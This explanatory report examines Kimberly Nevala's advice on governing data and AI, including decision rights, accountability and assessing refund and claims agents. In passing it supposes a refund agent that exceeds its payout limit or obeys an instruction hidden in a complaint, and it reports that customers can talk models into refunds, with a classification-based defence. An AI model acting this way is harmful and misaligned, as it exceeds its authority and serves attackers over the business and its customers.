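# Kimberly Nevala on how companies should govern data and AI

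## Nevala's work and the case for building AI governance on data governance

Kimberly Nevala is a strategic advisor at SAS, which sells software for analyzing data and for governing data and AI. Nevala advises companies on what AI can do for them and how to control it. Nevala's central recommendation is that companies should treat AI governance as an extension of the work they already do, or ought to do, on their data.

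Nevala came to AI from data management. According to DBTA, a trade publication for database professionals, Nevala was a principal consultant at Baseline Consulting Group, a business and data strategy firm, before joining SAS. A biography at KMWorld, which covers knowledge management, lists Nevala as a director on the SAS Best Practices team, running client workshops on subjects such as data governance. Nevala's column in DBTA's magazine *Big Data Quarterly* began in December 2019, and DBTA listed 28 pieces by September 2026. Nevala also hosts SAS's *Pondering AI*, a podcast of interviews with researchers, advocates and data scientists. SAS states that the opinions on the podcast belong to the presenters and do not represent the company. SAS still has a commercial interest in Nevala's advice, because it stands to earn more when companies invest in governance, as Nevala recommends.

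### The terms, and an example

A furniture retailer that keeps its customers' names, addresses and orders has to decide what counts as an active customer, who may correct an address, how long to keep old orders and whether the marketing team may see them. Data governance is the set of rules, roles and processes a company uses to decide how it creates, shares, protects and uses data. A data steward is an employee responsible for the definition, quality and proper use of one set of data. For example, the steward for the customer file would notice that two shops record the same street differently and get it fixed.

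Now suppose the retailer buys a model that predicts which refund claims are fraudulent. AI governance covers who decides whether, where and how the company builds and uses such systems, and by what standards. The retailer might also install an agentic AI system, which uses tools to carry out a task of several steps instead of only producing an answer. Such a system could read the claim, look up the order, send the money and book a van to collect the sofa.

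SAS's *Understanding AI governance* (2024) compares data governance to managing a restaurant's inventory, model governance to creating its menu, and AI governance to running the whole restaurant. By this analogy, a company needs good data governance to govern AI well, but good data governance is not enough.

### The argument of 2019

In *Opportunity and Threat*, an article DBTA published in December 2019, Nevala explains how AI and data governance depend on each other. Nevala compares governance, which many people see as bureaucracy that slows them down, to the brakes on a car: "brakes allow cars to go fast". A company that can stop an AI system before it treats customers unfairly can let the system do more. Nevala also argues that AI helps data governance in return, by making it easier to do and to justify, but makes the consequences of doing it badly more serious.

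The justification comes from treating data as an asset. Companies had long called data an asset but could not connect spending on it to results. An AI product such as a chatbot makes the connection visible because its results depend on the data that went into it. Such a product also gives companies a reason to collect information deliberately. The furniture retailer can process a return without knowing why the customer sent the sofa back, but a model that predicts returns needs the reason, so the retailer starts asking for it. Nevala conceded that data did not yet appear on balance sheets.

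AI can also do some of the tedious work, an approach Nevala calls augmented data management. Software can sort incoming data, tag what is private, propose links between sources, match records that describe the same person, and score the quality of a data feed against known values. Nevala reports that a global pharmaceutical company manages more than 80% of its core datasets through automated processes. The article does not name the company or explain which datasets count as core and how much human work remains, so the figure shows at most that a company was trying this at scale in 2019.

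Nevala warned that such tools need training on a company's own data and people to correct them. The training is now less necessary, since a general-purpose language model can sort an unfamiliar column of addresses without any training on the retailer's records, but someone still has to check the result. Adoption has been slower than the technology. In the EDM Association's *Global Data Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), a survey by a trade association for data managers, fewer than a quarter of organizations were actively using AI to manage data, and fewer than a quarter were actively managing data for use in AI. Among software and technology firms, the shares were 47% and 52%.

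The remaining benefit is augmented analytics, AI that helps people get answers out of data. *Opportunity and Threat* describes a manager who asks for sales figures in ordinary speech, software that explains a chart in plain English, and systems that send an alert when a business measure looks abnormal. These uses are familiar in 2026, but Nevala's reservation that generating an insight is not the same as understanding it still applies.

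Nevala begins the case that AI raises the need for governance with data literacy. Beyond taking courses on policies and tools, staff have to learn to ask questions that data can answer, to present findings so that somebody acts on them, and to recognize when data is good enough, since another month of cleaning may cost more than it returns. They also have to accept accountability for the data they produce or use. Nevala gives the mission of data governance as "to maximize value and manage risk", and staff who know only the compliance rules can at most help manage risk.

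Nevala uses the term "digital guardianship" for a higher standard than compliance, which only requires a company to avoid doing wrong. A guardian uses information in ways that serve the customer as well as itself, on terms both understand. AI makes this harder because its outputs are not fully predictable and some will be mistakes. Nevala therefore wants several departments and the customers to help decide which mistakes are tolerable. For the retailer, this means asking customers how they would feel about a system that wrongly flags one in fifty honest refund claims as fraud.

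On privacy, security and appropriate use, *Opportunity and Threat* focuses on how AI systems combine data. Older controls protected particular fields, such as a name or a card number, so they do not stop an AI system from combining fields that look harmless alone. For example, a retailer could infer a good deal about somebody's private life from an order for a cot, a change of address and a cancelled double bed. Nevala adds that European and Californian privacy laws give people rights to object to machine-made decisions and to have a human review them, and a reviewer needs some idea of how the machine reached its decision. Explanation tools can estimate which factors weighed most, but they cannot establish whether the outcome was right or fair.

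The comparison with brakes implies that companies with good governance get further with AI, and there is some evidence for this. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 353 data, analytics and AI leaders and found that organizations reporting successful AI initiatives invest up to four times more, as a share of revenue, in foundations than those with poor outcomes. Those foundations include data quality and governance, but also staff skills and change management, and success could as easily lead to the spending as result from it. Drexel LeBow and Precisely's *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026), by a university business school and a data software vendor, covers 505 data and analytics leaders at larger companies. Of those with a data governance program, 71% reported high trust in their data, compared with 50% of those without one. This is also a correlation,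 and the respondents were rating their own departments.

### How much governance is enough

Nevala had already argued against governing everything in an earlier article, KMWorld's *Data Governance as Usual*, which says a program is complete when it has the minimum governance and data management needed to get the job done. Nevala considers frameworks and maturity models, which list the capabilities an organization should have and grade it on each, useful for a health check but not as a blueprint. The minimum changes as the business changes, so the program needs a plan that follows business objectives.

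Under this rule, the company invites to each meeting only the people whom a problem affects or who have a say in the decision, rather than every steward and council member. Staff check data quality and risk as part of ordinary software development, and make routine decisions close to where the data originates. Stewards, councils and executives handle exceptions. At the retailer, for example, a shop assistant can correct an address on the spot, but a proposal to sell addresses to an insurer goes to the executives.

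In *Information Governance in Principle or Practice?*, Nevala gives an example of governance that fails this test. An online service asked Nevala, a returning customer, to verify identity before completing a purchase. Nevala did not want to hand over a government ID and chose the alternative, which was to use an account with another online provider. Nevala created a new email account, and three minutes later the service considered the identity verified. The check took up everybody's time and proved nothing about who was buying.

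The rule is sensible, but it gives no way to tell in advance where the minimum lies, and a company that guesses too low may learn of it from a regulator or a newspaper. This matters more for a refund agent than for a quarterly sales report, because the agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of claims before anybody checks.

Some evidence supports tying governance to a business plan. In a survey by Drexel LeBow and Precisely, 40% of companies with data governance but no data strategy had high trust in their data, compared with 61% of companies with a strategy but no governance. Some of these groups are probably small, but the result counts against the claim that governance is good in itself.

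### Has AI pushed companies into governing their data?

Nevala ended the 2019 article hoping that AI might finally push data governance "over the starting line". In the November 2025 column *Agentic AI Runs the Governance Gauntlet*, Nevala hoped that agentic AI would move governance "off the page and into serious practice". Nevala reasoned that an agent works only if people have designed and constrained each step, which tests every part of a company's governance. The second hope implies that the first had not been widely fulfilled.

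Some practitioners think it is coming true now. In *AI governance*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Wallace describes nearly ten years of begging colleagues at a technology company to label their data. Wallace, who directs data and AI governance at Adobe, found that nobody objected to governance until it required them to do something, and then they had no reason to comply. "AI is that reason," Wallace writes, because it makes the old gaps impossible to ignore.

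Survey evidence gives less support to the idea that AI has pushed companies to start data management programs. The EDM Association surveyed more than 435 organizations in over 50 countries between October 2025 and February 2026 and found that 89% had a formal program, a share consistent with earlier years. The share of programs less than three years old fell from 57% in 2020 to 33%. However, the survey had little room to show growth, because the association recruited largely among its own members, partners and event audiences, who were likely to have programs already.

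Having a program is also a low bar. The EDM Association grades each capability from 1 to 6 and counts a score of 5 or more as achieved. In governance, 39.9% of responses reached that level (47.4% in finance and 34.2% elsewhere). Governance was still the strongest of the eight areas surveyed. Only 18% reported a sustainable funding model. The association concludes that governance is improving but not keeping pace with the demands of AI. By Nevala's rule of the minimum, a low grade on a maturity model need not mean failure, since a small firm may have all the governance it needs, but this is harder to argue when governance has no lasting budget.

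In Drexel LeBow and Precisely's survey, 52% of respondents said AI was the main influence on their data programs, and 83% had a data governance program. AI has brought the attention Nevala hoped for, but 48% had not put in place a program to govern the data used for AI, where AI most needs governance.

### Whether AI needs governance of its own

Some specialists doubt that data governance is the right foundation. Gartner's conference session *Crossroads Debate Data and Analytics Governance Versus AI Governance* starts from the premise that AI introduces risks data and analytics governance may not be equipped to handle, and asks whether it is time for a separate discipline with a fresh mandate. Gartner analyst Stephen Kennedy takes a firmer position in IIoT World's *AI Governance vs Data Governance*, holding that AI governance requires a fundamentally different organizational structure. The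 same article gives a reason for caution about the foundation itself, citing a 2025 Gartner survey in which only 55% of data and analytics teams rated themselves effective at managing governance policies. That was the lowest score among 14 capabilities, compared with 85% for building analytics solutions.

The retailer's refund agent illustrates the objection. Even if every order and address in the file were correct, the agent could still refuse honest claims, pay out more than its limit or follow an instruction that a fraudster had hidden in a complaint. Somebody has to test how the agent behaves and decide what it may do, and a data steward may have neither the skills nor the authority to do so.

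Companies assign AI governance to different teams. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) drew on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. Privacy teams and legal and compliance teams each had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of cases, IT in 17%, and data governance in 10%. A larger share, 44%, told the IAPP that their data governance teams had or would have additional responsibility for AI. In a survey of data leaders by Drexel LeBow and Precisely, 40% had extended existing data governance to AI, while 23% had set up a separate effort. The results probably differ partly because of who answered, since the IAPP is an association of privacy professionals and each profession tends to see its own discipline as the natural base for AI governance.

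The best direct evidence for Nevala's side is that companies that extended their data governance reported the strongest outcomes. Those with a separate AI program came second, and those that cut back data governance to concentrate on AI came last. This evidence is thin, though, because companies with good data governance had more to extend and may have done better whatever structure they chose. Leaders also rate their own departments generously. In this survey, 87% of them called their data ready for AI, compared with 12% of respondents in the previous year's survey, which included hands-on staff and many smaller companies. Drexel LeBow and Precisely attribute much of the change to the different respondents.

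In an April 2022 column, Nevala offers a way to resolve the dispute, arguing that a company's existing governance processes may suffice for AI but its existing objectives and metrics likely do not. The retailer can keep the committee that approves new uses of customer data and the route by which staff report problems, but it has to change what the committee looks at. The number of honest customers turned away might reveal a bad refund agent, while the share of complete addresses in the customer file will not.

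This answer concedes a good part of the objection, since new objectives and metrics are much of what a separate discipline would bring, and it spares the company a second bureaucracy. But it assumes that the existing processes work. If a governance committee meets twice a year and nobody follows its rulings, making it responsible for AI as well will not help much, and most organizations have yet to reach the level the EDM Association counts as achieved. The answer also predates systems that act on their own. A committee that reviews proposals every month can approve an agent, but it cannot catch the agent paying the wrong people between meetings.

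## Deciding who makes which decisions and who answers for them

The furniture retailer's committee can approve or reject a refund agent only if the company has first given it the right to make that decision. Decision rights specify who may make which decisions. Accountability is the duty of a named person or group to answer for a decision and its results. The Data Governance Institute, which publishes guidance for people who run data programs, says that before a company makes any rule about data, it should decide who gets to make the rule, when and by what process.

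Nevala had made a similar case by December 2013 in *Data Governance*, an article for TDWI, an education and research organization for data professionals. The article was about big data, including social media posts whose authors might not know that a company was collecting them. Appropriate use of such data differs between companies, depending on the law, company policy and risk tolerance, which is how much error or harm an organization has decided it can accept in pursuing a goal.

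Without decision rights, Nevala wrote, individuals judge each case for themselves, and two people may treat the same data differently. In other cases, business and IT staff argue until the project stalls, or the decision goes by default to "those who speak the loudest or the longest". Legal worries can also stop a sound project, because "no" nearly always seems safer than "yes". Nevala concluded that good governance speeds companies up, which is also the point of the later comparison with brakes. The article gives no cases or figures to support this, but an employee who knows whose approval is needed does not have to persuade everybody else.

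### Fitting decision rights to the company

Nevala calls decision rights "the crux of governance" in *Three Common Governance Mistakes*, a February 2023 column in DBTA. The column draws on an earlier job repairing governance programs after the original consultants had left. The clients had thick binders of organization charts that looked familiar except for the names, but their leaders tried to avoid owning the program.

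One of the mistakes was copying another company's framework. Programs share common elements, but how they work depends on the company. Another was relying on the organization chart, since people make many important decisions outside it. Nevala wants governance to accommodate a company's "commonly known but undocumented interpersonal networks". At the retailer, the chart may put the head of customer service in charge of refund rules, while everybody knows that the rules won't change until a long-serving warehouse manager agrees. Companies also make the mistake of not updating the program. If the same people sit on the same councils and discuss the same issues every year, Nevala says, governance has fallen behind the business.

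The 2019 DBTA article on AI and data governance gives a general rule for who answers for data. Data consumers, the people who use it, answer for using it within the law and company policy, while data producers answer for making it readily available to the rest of the company. Nevala's reason is that a central office can't control all the data now that so many people create and use it.

Under this rule, the retailer's shops have to make their order records available, and the marketing team has to answer for what it predicts from them. But marketing cannot judge whether a use is appropriate without knowing how the shops collected the data and what they told customers at the time, so data producers have to pass on that history with the records.

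### Governance as guidance for people

Nevala developed the idea furthest in *Governance Is for People, Not Machines*, published in DBTA in October 2025. Nevala argues that data and AI systems are inanimate objects, however human their interfaces seem, and that only people decide whether, why, where and how to build and deploy them. Governance covers those decisions and their effects, so its purpose is to guide human decision-making. Nevala applies this to agentic AI too.

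In Nevala's view, governance happens in the decisions employees make every day, rather than in policy documents or RACI matrices (tables of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task). Employees decide which problems to try to solve, which technology to use, what to allow it to do and when to stop. Executives' statements of values are easier to see, but employees' decisions determine whether the program has worked.

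The argument depends on the claim that an AI system cannot answer for its results, so the people who chose to use it must. Whether AI systems are inanimate matters less than it seems, because a dog is animate and its owner still answers for its bite. People remain accountable when an agent acts outside its instructions, but the accountable person then answers for having let it run, and may never have seen the particular choice that did the damage.

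Nevala's 2025 column is also in some tension with her 2023 column. In 2025 she listed "Who gets to make what decisions?" among the mechanisms that people talk about too much, alongside policy drafting and monitoring tools, but in 2023 she treated the same question as the crux. The two positions are compatible if Nevala means that a decision right counts only when somebody exercises it. Still, a manager who read only the 2025 column could conclude that writing down decision rights is a waste of time.

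Nevala warns against what the column calls feature-led governance, in which a product's capabilities set the limits on its use. This lets the vendor decide how the product may be used. Because most companies buy software from many vendors, each application then comes with its own ethical standards and level of risk. Nevala accepts that new technology can raise new questions or remove the reason for an earlier refusal, but argues that it should not, as a rule, change a company's values or red lines.

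### Programs that ask questions and ignore the answers

In her April 2022 DBTA column, which calls for new objectives and metrics, Nevala argues that every organization has some kind of governance. Formal governance consists of principles, policies and processes. Informal governance, which she considers more influential, is the behavior that leaders and colleagues model and reward. By this account, even a company that cheats its customers has governance, because somebody sets its sales targets and pays the bonuses. A company's objectives and rewards therefore matter more to how it behaves than whether it has a governance program.

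Some evidence for this comes from the technology industry. According to *How can we know if you are serious* (2025), a philosophy paper on corporate ethics offices, several firms set up such offices, advertised them as proof of good behavior and then closed them.

In May 2022, in DBTA's *Governance*, Nevala gave five signs that a program asks questions without acting on the answers. The reviewers may work only from a fixed checklist, although a factory's quality control system and a credit assessment raise different problems. They may ask why the company should go ahead but never why it should not. A single team may ask all the questions, or answer them all. It may be unclear who decides what, or how to appeal a decision. Finally, the outcome may be settled in advance. To test for this, Nevala asks what would happen if a reviewer found a problem, and whether the company has ever paused or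 scrapped a project as a result.

Of these, the record of stopped projects is the easiest for an outsider to check. But it can be misleading, because a small company with three modest AI projects may never have had reason to stop one, and teams that know the rules may drop bad ideas before a reviewer sees them.

### An example: a vendor's new feature

Suppose the supplier of the retailer's customer service software releases an update with an AI feature that reads customer records and predicts who is about to shop elsewhere. The marketing team wants to offer those people a discount, and turning the feature on takes one click.

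If the retailer lets features lead, somebody clicks. If it follows Nevala's advice, it divides the matter into several decisions, perhaps like this:

| Decision | Who decides | What the retailer writes down | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kinds of prediction about customers are acceptable | The executives, before any particular product comes up | Permitted purposes and red lines | Each team adopts its vendor's default settings |
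| Whether to use this feature | The head of marketing, as data consumer | The purpose, the expected benefit and the case against | Staff cannot name the person who approved it |
| Which records the feature may read | The manager of customer records, as data producer, with legal advice | The fields, how the shops collected them and what the vendor may keep | The feature reads complaint notes that mention a divorce |
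| When to switch it off | The head of customer service | The level of error or complaints that triggers a pause | Complaints mount while two departments discuss whose job it is |
| Who settles a dispute | The chief operating officer | The ruling and the reason | The more persistent department wins |

The manager of customer records might refuse to release the complaint notes. Marketing appeals, and the chief operating officer rules that the feature can run on order history alone. Six months later, the vendor extends the feature so that it automatically sets the size of each discount. This extension needs a new decision because the original approval was for a specific purpose. A general approval of the AI feature would have covered the change without anybody noticing.

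The paperwork can fit on a page or two, and some companies already keep something like it. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 US product managers, most of them in technology companies, about the responsible use of generative AI. One described an internal tool that tracks all the data a product uses, including its license terms and how the company collected it. Each approval produces a number that goes into the product's record, and the manager can give that number to security, compliance or accounting staff who have questions.

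### Whether the chart is at fault

In *What Companies Get Wrong About Decision Rights*, Greer, Jordan and Sytch (2026) share Nevala's doubts about RACI matrices but argue that the tool is sound and that companies misapply it. In their version, one accountable person makes the final decision after debating it with two to four responsible people. Those consulted supply expertise, and those informed help carry out the decision.

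Their main example is a medical technology company that was considering a new post of chief innovation officer. The chief executive was supposed to decide in a meeting with four colleagues. Instead, all 12 members of the executive team attended, argued for 90 minutes and decided nothing. Managers at an e-commerce company filled spreadsheets with thousands of decisions, each with its own roles, and their teams looked at the file once.

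Greer and colleagues recommend agreeing on goals before roles, letting the people involved help assign the roles, describing what each role involves in practice, and changing the roles from one decision to the next. The medical technology company began to write the goal and the accountable person beside each agenda item, and to invite only the people with a part in the decision. Greer and colleagues report that the company then made better decisions faster, though they had advised it and give no measurements.

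The consulting firm McKinsey says in *The limits of RACI* that RACI often makes things worse because nobody can tell from the labels who decides, and too many people end up with a vote or a veto. It proposes four other roles (deciders, advisors, recommenders and execution stakeholders) and gives only the deciders a vote.

Some of Greer and colleagues' evidence supports McKinsey. They polled 30 partners at a consultancy that had used RACI for years. Half thought the accountable person had the final say, and half thought the responsible person did. They report similar disagreement at nearly every organization they have worked with. The labels are probably part of the problem, since so many experienced users misread them. But McKinsey sells advice on organization, and neither side compares companies that use different schemes.

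The retailer's choice of scheme matters less than whether anyone consults it. Nevala is right that a chart nobody uses has no effect. But the medical technology company used its chart to decide who came to each meeting, and the chart did affect daily decisions there.

### How responsibility goes missing

When a company names one person to decide, everybody else may stop thinking about the matter, and none of these schemes removes that risk. Steven Kelts, who lectures at Princeton, described how this happens in Pondering AI's *Ethics for Engineers with Steven Kelts* (2025). An engineer notices a possible harm, the boss says that the ethics review board handles such things, and the engineer stops looking. Yet the engineers know which data and training objective they chose, and a board may not. Kelts sees a place for review boards, but wants engineers to treat what they know as part of the decision.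 Pay can also discourage them from speaking up, for instance when their stock options are about to vest and raising an alarm might delay the product.

Nevala pressed Kelts on the common excuse that developers cannot be responsible for what other people do with their technology. Kelts agreed that nobody can answer for everyone, and said trying to would lead to burnout. But Kelts said people can answer for what they control and voice concern about what they do not. For example, a gun manufacturer with no moral objection to guns would still fit a safety catch. Nevala concluded that every organization has some basic level of accountability, whatever model it builds.

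Smith and colleagues found that product managers also tended to look to others to take responsibility. Earlier research had described them as gatekeepers because engineers and ethics staff saw them as the people who decide, but the product managers saw themselves as upholding standards set by their superiors. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already checked the product. One spoke of "trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

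The researchers also surveyed 303 people in product roles, about half of them product managers. About 77% said they or their teams lacked clarity about what responsible use looks like, while only 17% reported a lack of clarity about expectations or relevance to their role. This suggests that settling who decides, which Nevala calls the crux, would not solve the more common problem, because the person who decides still needs a standard to apply. But the 17% may be too low, because people who wrongly assume that another team is responsible will not report any confusion.

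The survey also gives reason to value documents more than Nevala does in her 2025 column. Respondents whose companies had a policy on generative AI had higher odds of following each of the eight responsible practices in the survey, from about twice the odds for auditing AI tools to 14 times for adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave. Leadership commitment was also associated with about two to four times the odds of following each practice. However, respondents were reporting on themselves, and leaders who care about the subject are more likely to write policies in the first place.

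Formal AI governance can still fail in practice, as Ravit Dotan, an AI ethics researcher and governance advisor, explained in Pondering AI's *Reframing Responsible AI with Ravit Dotan* (2025). Dotan had studied the gap between policy and practice with 32 participants. Large companies typically set up a review with a form or a committee. Some teams found the review so burdensome that they described a new feature as a change to an old one to avoid it. Other companies built such an elaborate framework that they stopped adopting AI. Small companies often did good work without a policy, but that work might not survive as they grew. A few wrote policies only for outsiders to read.

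Nevala recognized the pattern from data governance, where companies had a thick binder on the shelf but still had basic errors in their data. Nevala also suggested that some tension between the people building products and the people checking them might be healthy. Dotan replied that companies create the trouble by giving ethics teams the job of stopping things. Dotan advised starting with the few units that care most and involving leadership and human resources, which shape the culture but often have no part in the discussion. Nevala agreed about starting small, having found as a consultant that a project in one area shows how the company really operates.

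Technology companies have also long used disclaimers to make users accountable for whatever goes wrong, according to Olivia Gambelin, an AI ethicist who advises companies, in Pondering AI's *Ethical by Design with Olivia Gambelin* (2025). Gambelin described a buyer that had nearly chosen a software vendor when it asked for the vendor's responsible AI policy. The vendor said the policy was proprietary, and the buyer went elsewhere. The retailer could ask its own supplier for such a policy before anyone turns on the new feature.

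Nevala asked whether companies were really being held to account more often or people were only talking about it. Gambelin thought the change was real and pointed to regulation, market demand and younger users, but offered no figures. They agreed that a list of values does little by itself, and Nevala guessed that most companies' lists would be 75% to 90% the same. Gambelin recommended defining each value for the whole company, then for each department and product, and revising the definitions with experience. The retailer's marketing team would then have a definition of privacy that applies to complaint notes.

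### Undocumented networks and the auditor

Nevala's advice to work with informal networks is realistic, but a company that relies on them may find it hard to prove who was accountable. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for companies to document roles, responsibilities and lines of communication for managing AI risk, and to make them clear throughout the organization. NIST is revising the framework, according to its online guide, *Govern*, but any auditor is likely to want similar documentation. Telling an auditor that everybody knows to ask the warehouse manager would probably not be enough, particularly if that manager has since retired.

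Nevala told Dotan that responsible practice in large companies sometimes depends on one person's relationships and political capital, and disappears when that person leaves. Relying on relationships also produces uneven results while the person is still there. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study based on 25 interviews with ethics workers at technology companies, found that they used persuasion and diplomacy to make up for missing structures. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI, reported that they succeeded with some teams and not with others. Product teams often called them in close to launch, and they had no authority to require important fixes. This resembles the problem Nevala warned of in 2013, but with decisions going to the best-connected person instead of the loudest.

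The retailer can use the network to choose the people it names. If the warehouse manager can in practice veto a refund rule, the company should either grant that veto in writing or take it away. It only has to record who decided, whose advice changed the decision and who objected, not every informal conversation. If people would rather not have their influence recorded, for example because the vendor is a friend, the company has a reason to look at that influence more closely.

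A written record can also be wrong. Greer and colleagues describe bosses who keep making decisions that officially belong to someone below them. An auditor who reads only the chart would miss this, so it would be better to ask a marketing assistant, a data steward and a shop manager separately who could have stopped the new feature. If they give three different names, the retailer has not settled who makes that decision, whatever its chart shows.

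## Assessing a proposed AI system before and after deployment

In a May 2021 column for DBTA, Nevala argued that even an excellent algorithm will make mistakes, though perhaps less often than a person, because nobody has data representing every past, present and future state of the world. She advises people deciding whether to use an AI system to start by asking when mistakes are likely, under what conditions and how often.

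When a vendor advertises 98% accuracy, the buyer learns only how often the system is right, not which cases it gets wrong. If the errors all involve customers who write in Spanish, the buyer has a much bigger problem than a 2% error rate suggests.

In September 2021 Nevala said that a company asking "why not?" as well as "why?" should consider whether an application might be a bad idea, miss its intended outcome, annoy the people it is meant for or fail to protect their dignity and liberties. A project's sponsors rarely prepare the case against it. But people can use "why not?" to stop any project. Under her May questions, an objector who says customers will hate the system must name the mistake they would hate and estimate how often it would happen.

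### Defining the use first

A company can't answer any of these questions until it says what the system is for. In October 2024 Nevala criticized the promotion of generative AI as an analytic Swiss Army knife, a comparison she called actively harmful. In her September 2026 column, she says the debate over whether AI is a tool, an environment or a new form of intelligence is good for dinner conversation but doesn't help a company that has to deploy and manage these systems. She also suspects that the vagueness is sometimes intentional, because calling a system general-purpose is a convenient way to avoid saying what it is for when it is too complicated to control and too powerful to do without.

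The label accurately describes many models. The same model can read an insurance claim, write to the claimant and repair the software that issues the payment. But an insurer that buys it "for productivity", rather than for a specific task such as sorting claims, has not defined what a mistake would be and so cannot count the model's mistakes. A successful trial also doesn't establish what the model is suited to, because, as Nevala wrote in November 2025, a language model by default always returns an answer.

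### The six parts of a decision profile

Nevala's most practical tool is the decision profile, which describes a single decision point in a system, such as whether an insurer should pay a small claim, rather than the whole system. Her May 2026 DBTA column, *Back to Basics*, lists six things to establish before anyone designs a model.

**Complexion** is the role the output plays in the decision. Showing a claims handler the repair invoice is informative, suggesting a payment of $350 is influential, and sending the $350 is determinative. Nevala says companies often overlook complexion, although it affects which kind of model is appropriate. It can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Jonny Holmström, who studies information systems at Umeå University, warns that advice can become action through a default setting or a new permission. In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (2026),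 he treats each increase in a system's independence as a new authorization that needs its own evidence.

**Error tolerance** is how accurate the results must be to be useful. The company has to consider its risk tolerance, the law, its policies and what customers expect. An insurer probably needs a separate figure for each type of error, because wrongly paying a claim costs it money, while refusing an honest claim hurts the customer.

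**Knock-on effects** are what comes before and after the decision. A customer whose claim is wrongly refused might lose the payout and also pay more for next year's policy, because the refusal stays on their record. This could happen even if each piece of software works as designed.

**Ability to adopt** covers what the person who receives the output needs to know to use it, and what might discourage them from using it well. If a manager counts how many claims a handler closes per hour, the handler has a reason to accept whatever the system outputs.

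**Data coverage** is the range of cases and people the data represents. It determines how much to rely on the output and which parts of the process the company can automate.

**Input reliability** covers how stable the incoming data is and how much volatility the system can handle. After a hailstorm, the insurer may receive blurred photographs and invoices from repair firms it has never dealt with.

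The column does not explain how to weigh one part of the profile against another, and it gives no example of a company that has used the profile. The questions are good, but two competent managers could answer them all and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

### A thousand insurance claims

Nevala also uses the example of insurance claims in her November 2025 column for DBTA. The column draws on a podcast conversation with Maximilian Vogel, co-founder of BIG PICTURE, a company that builds AI agents for businesses. Nevala considers it unlikely, and often undesirable, that an agent will take over an entire process, though companies tend to assume it must. In her example, the insurer should aim at the 80% of claims that fall into well-defined categories, typically low-value claims about a single event or item, and expect the agent to finish most of those.

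Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims. Apart from the 80%, the figures below are illustrative.

| Stage | Claims | Profile questions that set the number |
|---|---|---|
| In scope for the agent | 800 | Data coverage: which kinds of claim does the insurer have enough examples of? |
| Completed by the agent (90% of those in scope) | 720 | Complexion and input reliability: may the agent settle the claim, and is the paperwork clear enough? |
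| Escalated by the agent | 80 | Error tolerance: how much doubt is too much? |
| Handled by people (200 out of scope and 80 escalated) | 280 | Ability to adopt: do staff have the time and information to decide these well? |
| Completed but wrong (2% of 720) | about 14 | Error tolerance and knock-on effects: can the insurer and its customers live with these? |

An "80% automation" project therefore automates 72% of claims, and the 28% left for people include most of the difficult ones. To judge the agent's 14 mistakes, the insurer needs to know how its staff would have done on the same claims. If staff would have got 3% of the 720 claims wrong, they would have made about 22 mistakes. The agent is then an improvement, unless its mistakes are worse or fall on the same few customers.

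The number of claims the agent completes and its error rate also depend on each other. If the insurer makes the agent more cautious, it might complete only 640 claims and get 1% wrong, or about six. People would then handle 80 more claims to prevent eight mistakes, or ten claims for each mistake, assuming they made none themselves. At $20 a review, that is $200 per mistake. That seems too much to spend to prevent a $150 overpayment, but worth spending to prevent a mistake that leaves a family unable to replace its boiler. How cautious the agent should be depends on the insurer's risk tolerance, and Nevala says an agent cannot make that choice.

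Vogel's own targets are stricter. In Pondering AI's *To Be or Not to Be Agentic with Maximilian Vogel*, Vogel described agreements with clients to automate about 80% of cases and get 99% to 99.5% of those right. To reach 80%, Vogel's company selects about 85% of cases for automation and expects 5% to 7% to be passed to a person. Out of 1,000 claims, about 800 would be automated, with four to eight mistakes. These are a supplier's figures, and Vogel did not say how many clients had reached them.

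### When a claim must go to a person

Some claims should never go to the agent, such as Vogel's example of a destroyed house, which involves many documents and photographs and a great deal of money. The agent can handle claims for $300 or $400, which gives staff more time for claims like the house. Nevala also describes dividing the work by stage, so that the agent collects and prioritizes the information for every claim and a person takes over at a set point.

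Claims that become doubtful partway through are harder to catch. Vogel's team first tried asking the model whether to hand a case over to a person, but it almost never did so. The team then asked the client's experts what they would do in each awkward situation. If an email contained several customer numbers, for instance, staff might write back to ask which was right. The team trained the model to report low confidence in such cases, perhaps 0.4 or 0.6 on a scale from zero to one, so that they would go to a person. Newer models may estimate their own uncertainty better, but an insurer can find out only by testing them on claims whose correct outcome it already knows.

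An agent can be confident and wrong, so low confidence should not be the only trigger for escalating a case. Holmström's triggers for escalating a billing inquiry also include contradictory records, signs of fraud, a claim of hardship and repeated complaints. The insurer could use all of these, and might also escalate every refusal, since a customer who receives nothing may not have the savings to wait for an appeal.

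A refund agent needs a different safeguard against persuasion. Vogel said a clever customer can talk almost any model into a refund. In Vogel's systems, the model classifies the case, for example as a lost package, and the system selects a message and an amount that the client approved in advance. A sad story about a grandmother has no effect because the system has no category for it. The furniture retailer's refund agent could work the same way, though a dishonest customer could still lie about the package.

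For about three months before launch, Vogel's clients usually have a person approve every outgoing payment, letter and email. Accuracy typically rises from perhaps 97% to 99% in this period, because real cases reveal problems that were not in the test data. These problems support Nevala's view that it is folly to think a good demonstration is nearly a finished product. The review period costs money, and Vogel would not normally automate a process with fewer than 200 to 500 cases a month.

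### What to watch after launch

A system can do what its designers told it to and still cause harm. Keren Katz, who works on AI threats at the security company Tenable, calls this "success in the wrong context", a phrase Nevala adopted in the November 2025 column. In Pondering AI's *Agentic Insecurities with Keren Katz*, Katz described an employee who asked an assistant whether someone was a good manager and received that person's entire HR report. This happened without an attack, because the company had left the file open to all staff and the assistant made it easy to find. In another of Katz's examples, an AI system writes wrong values into a financial file and an accountant later relies on them.

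The insurer could have the same problem. An AI claims agent with access to every customer file might refuse a claim for a stolen bicycle because it found a medical note saying the customer could not ride. The reasoning might be sound, but the insurer collected the note for another purpose. An error rate would not reveal this, so somebody has to check which records the agent used as well as whether its answer was right.

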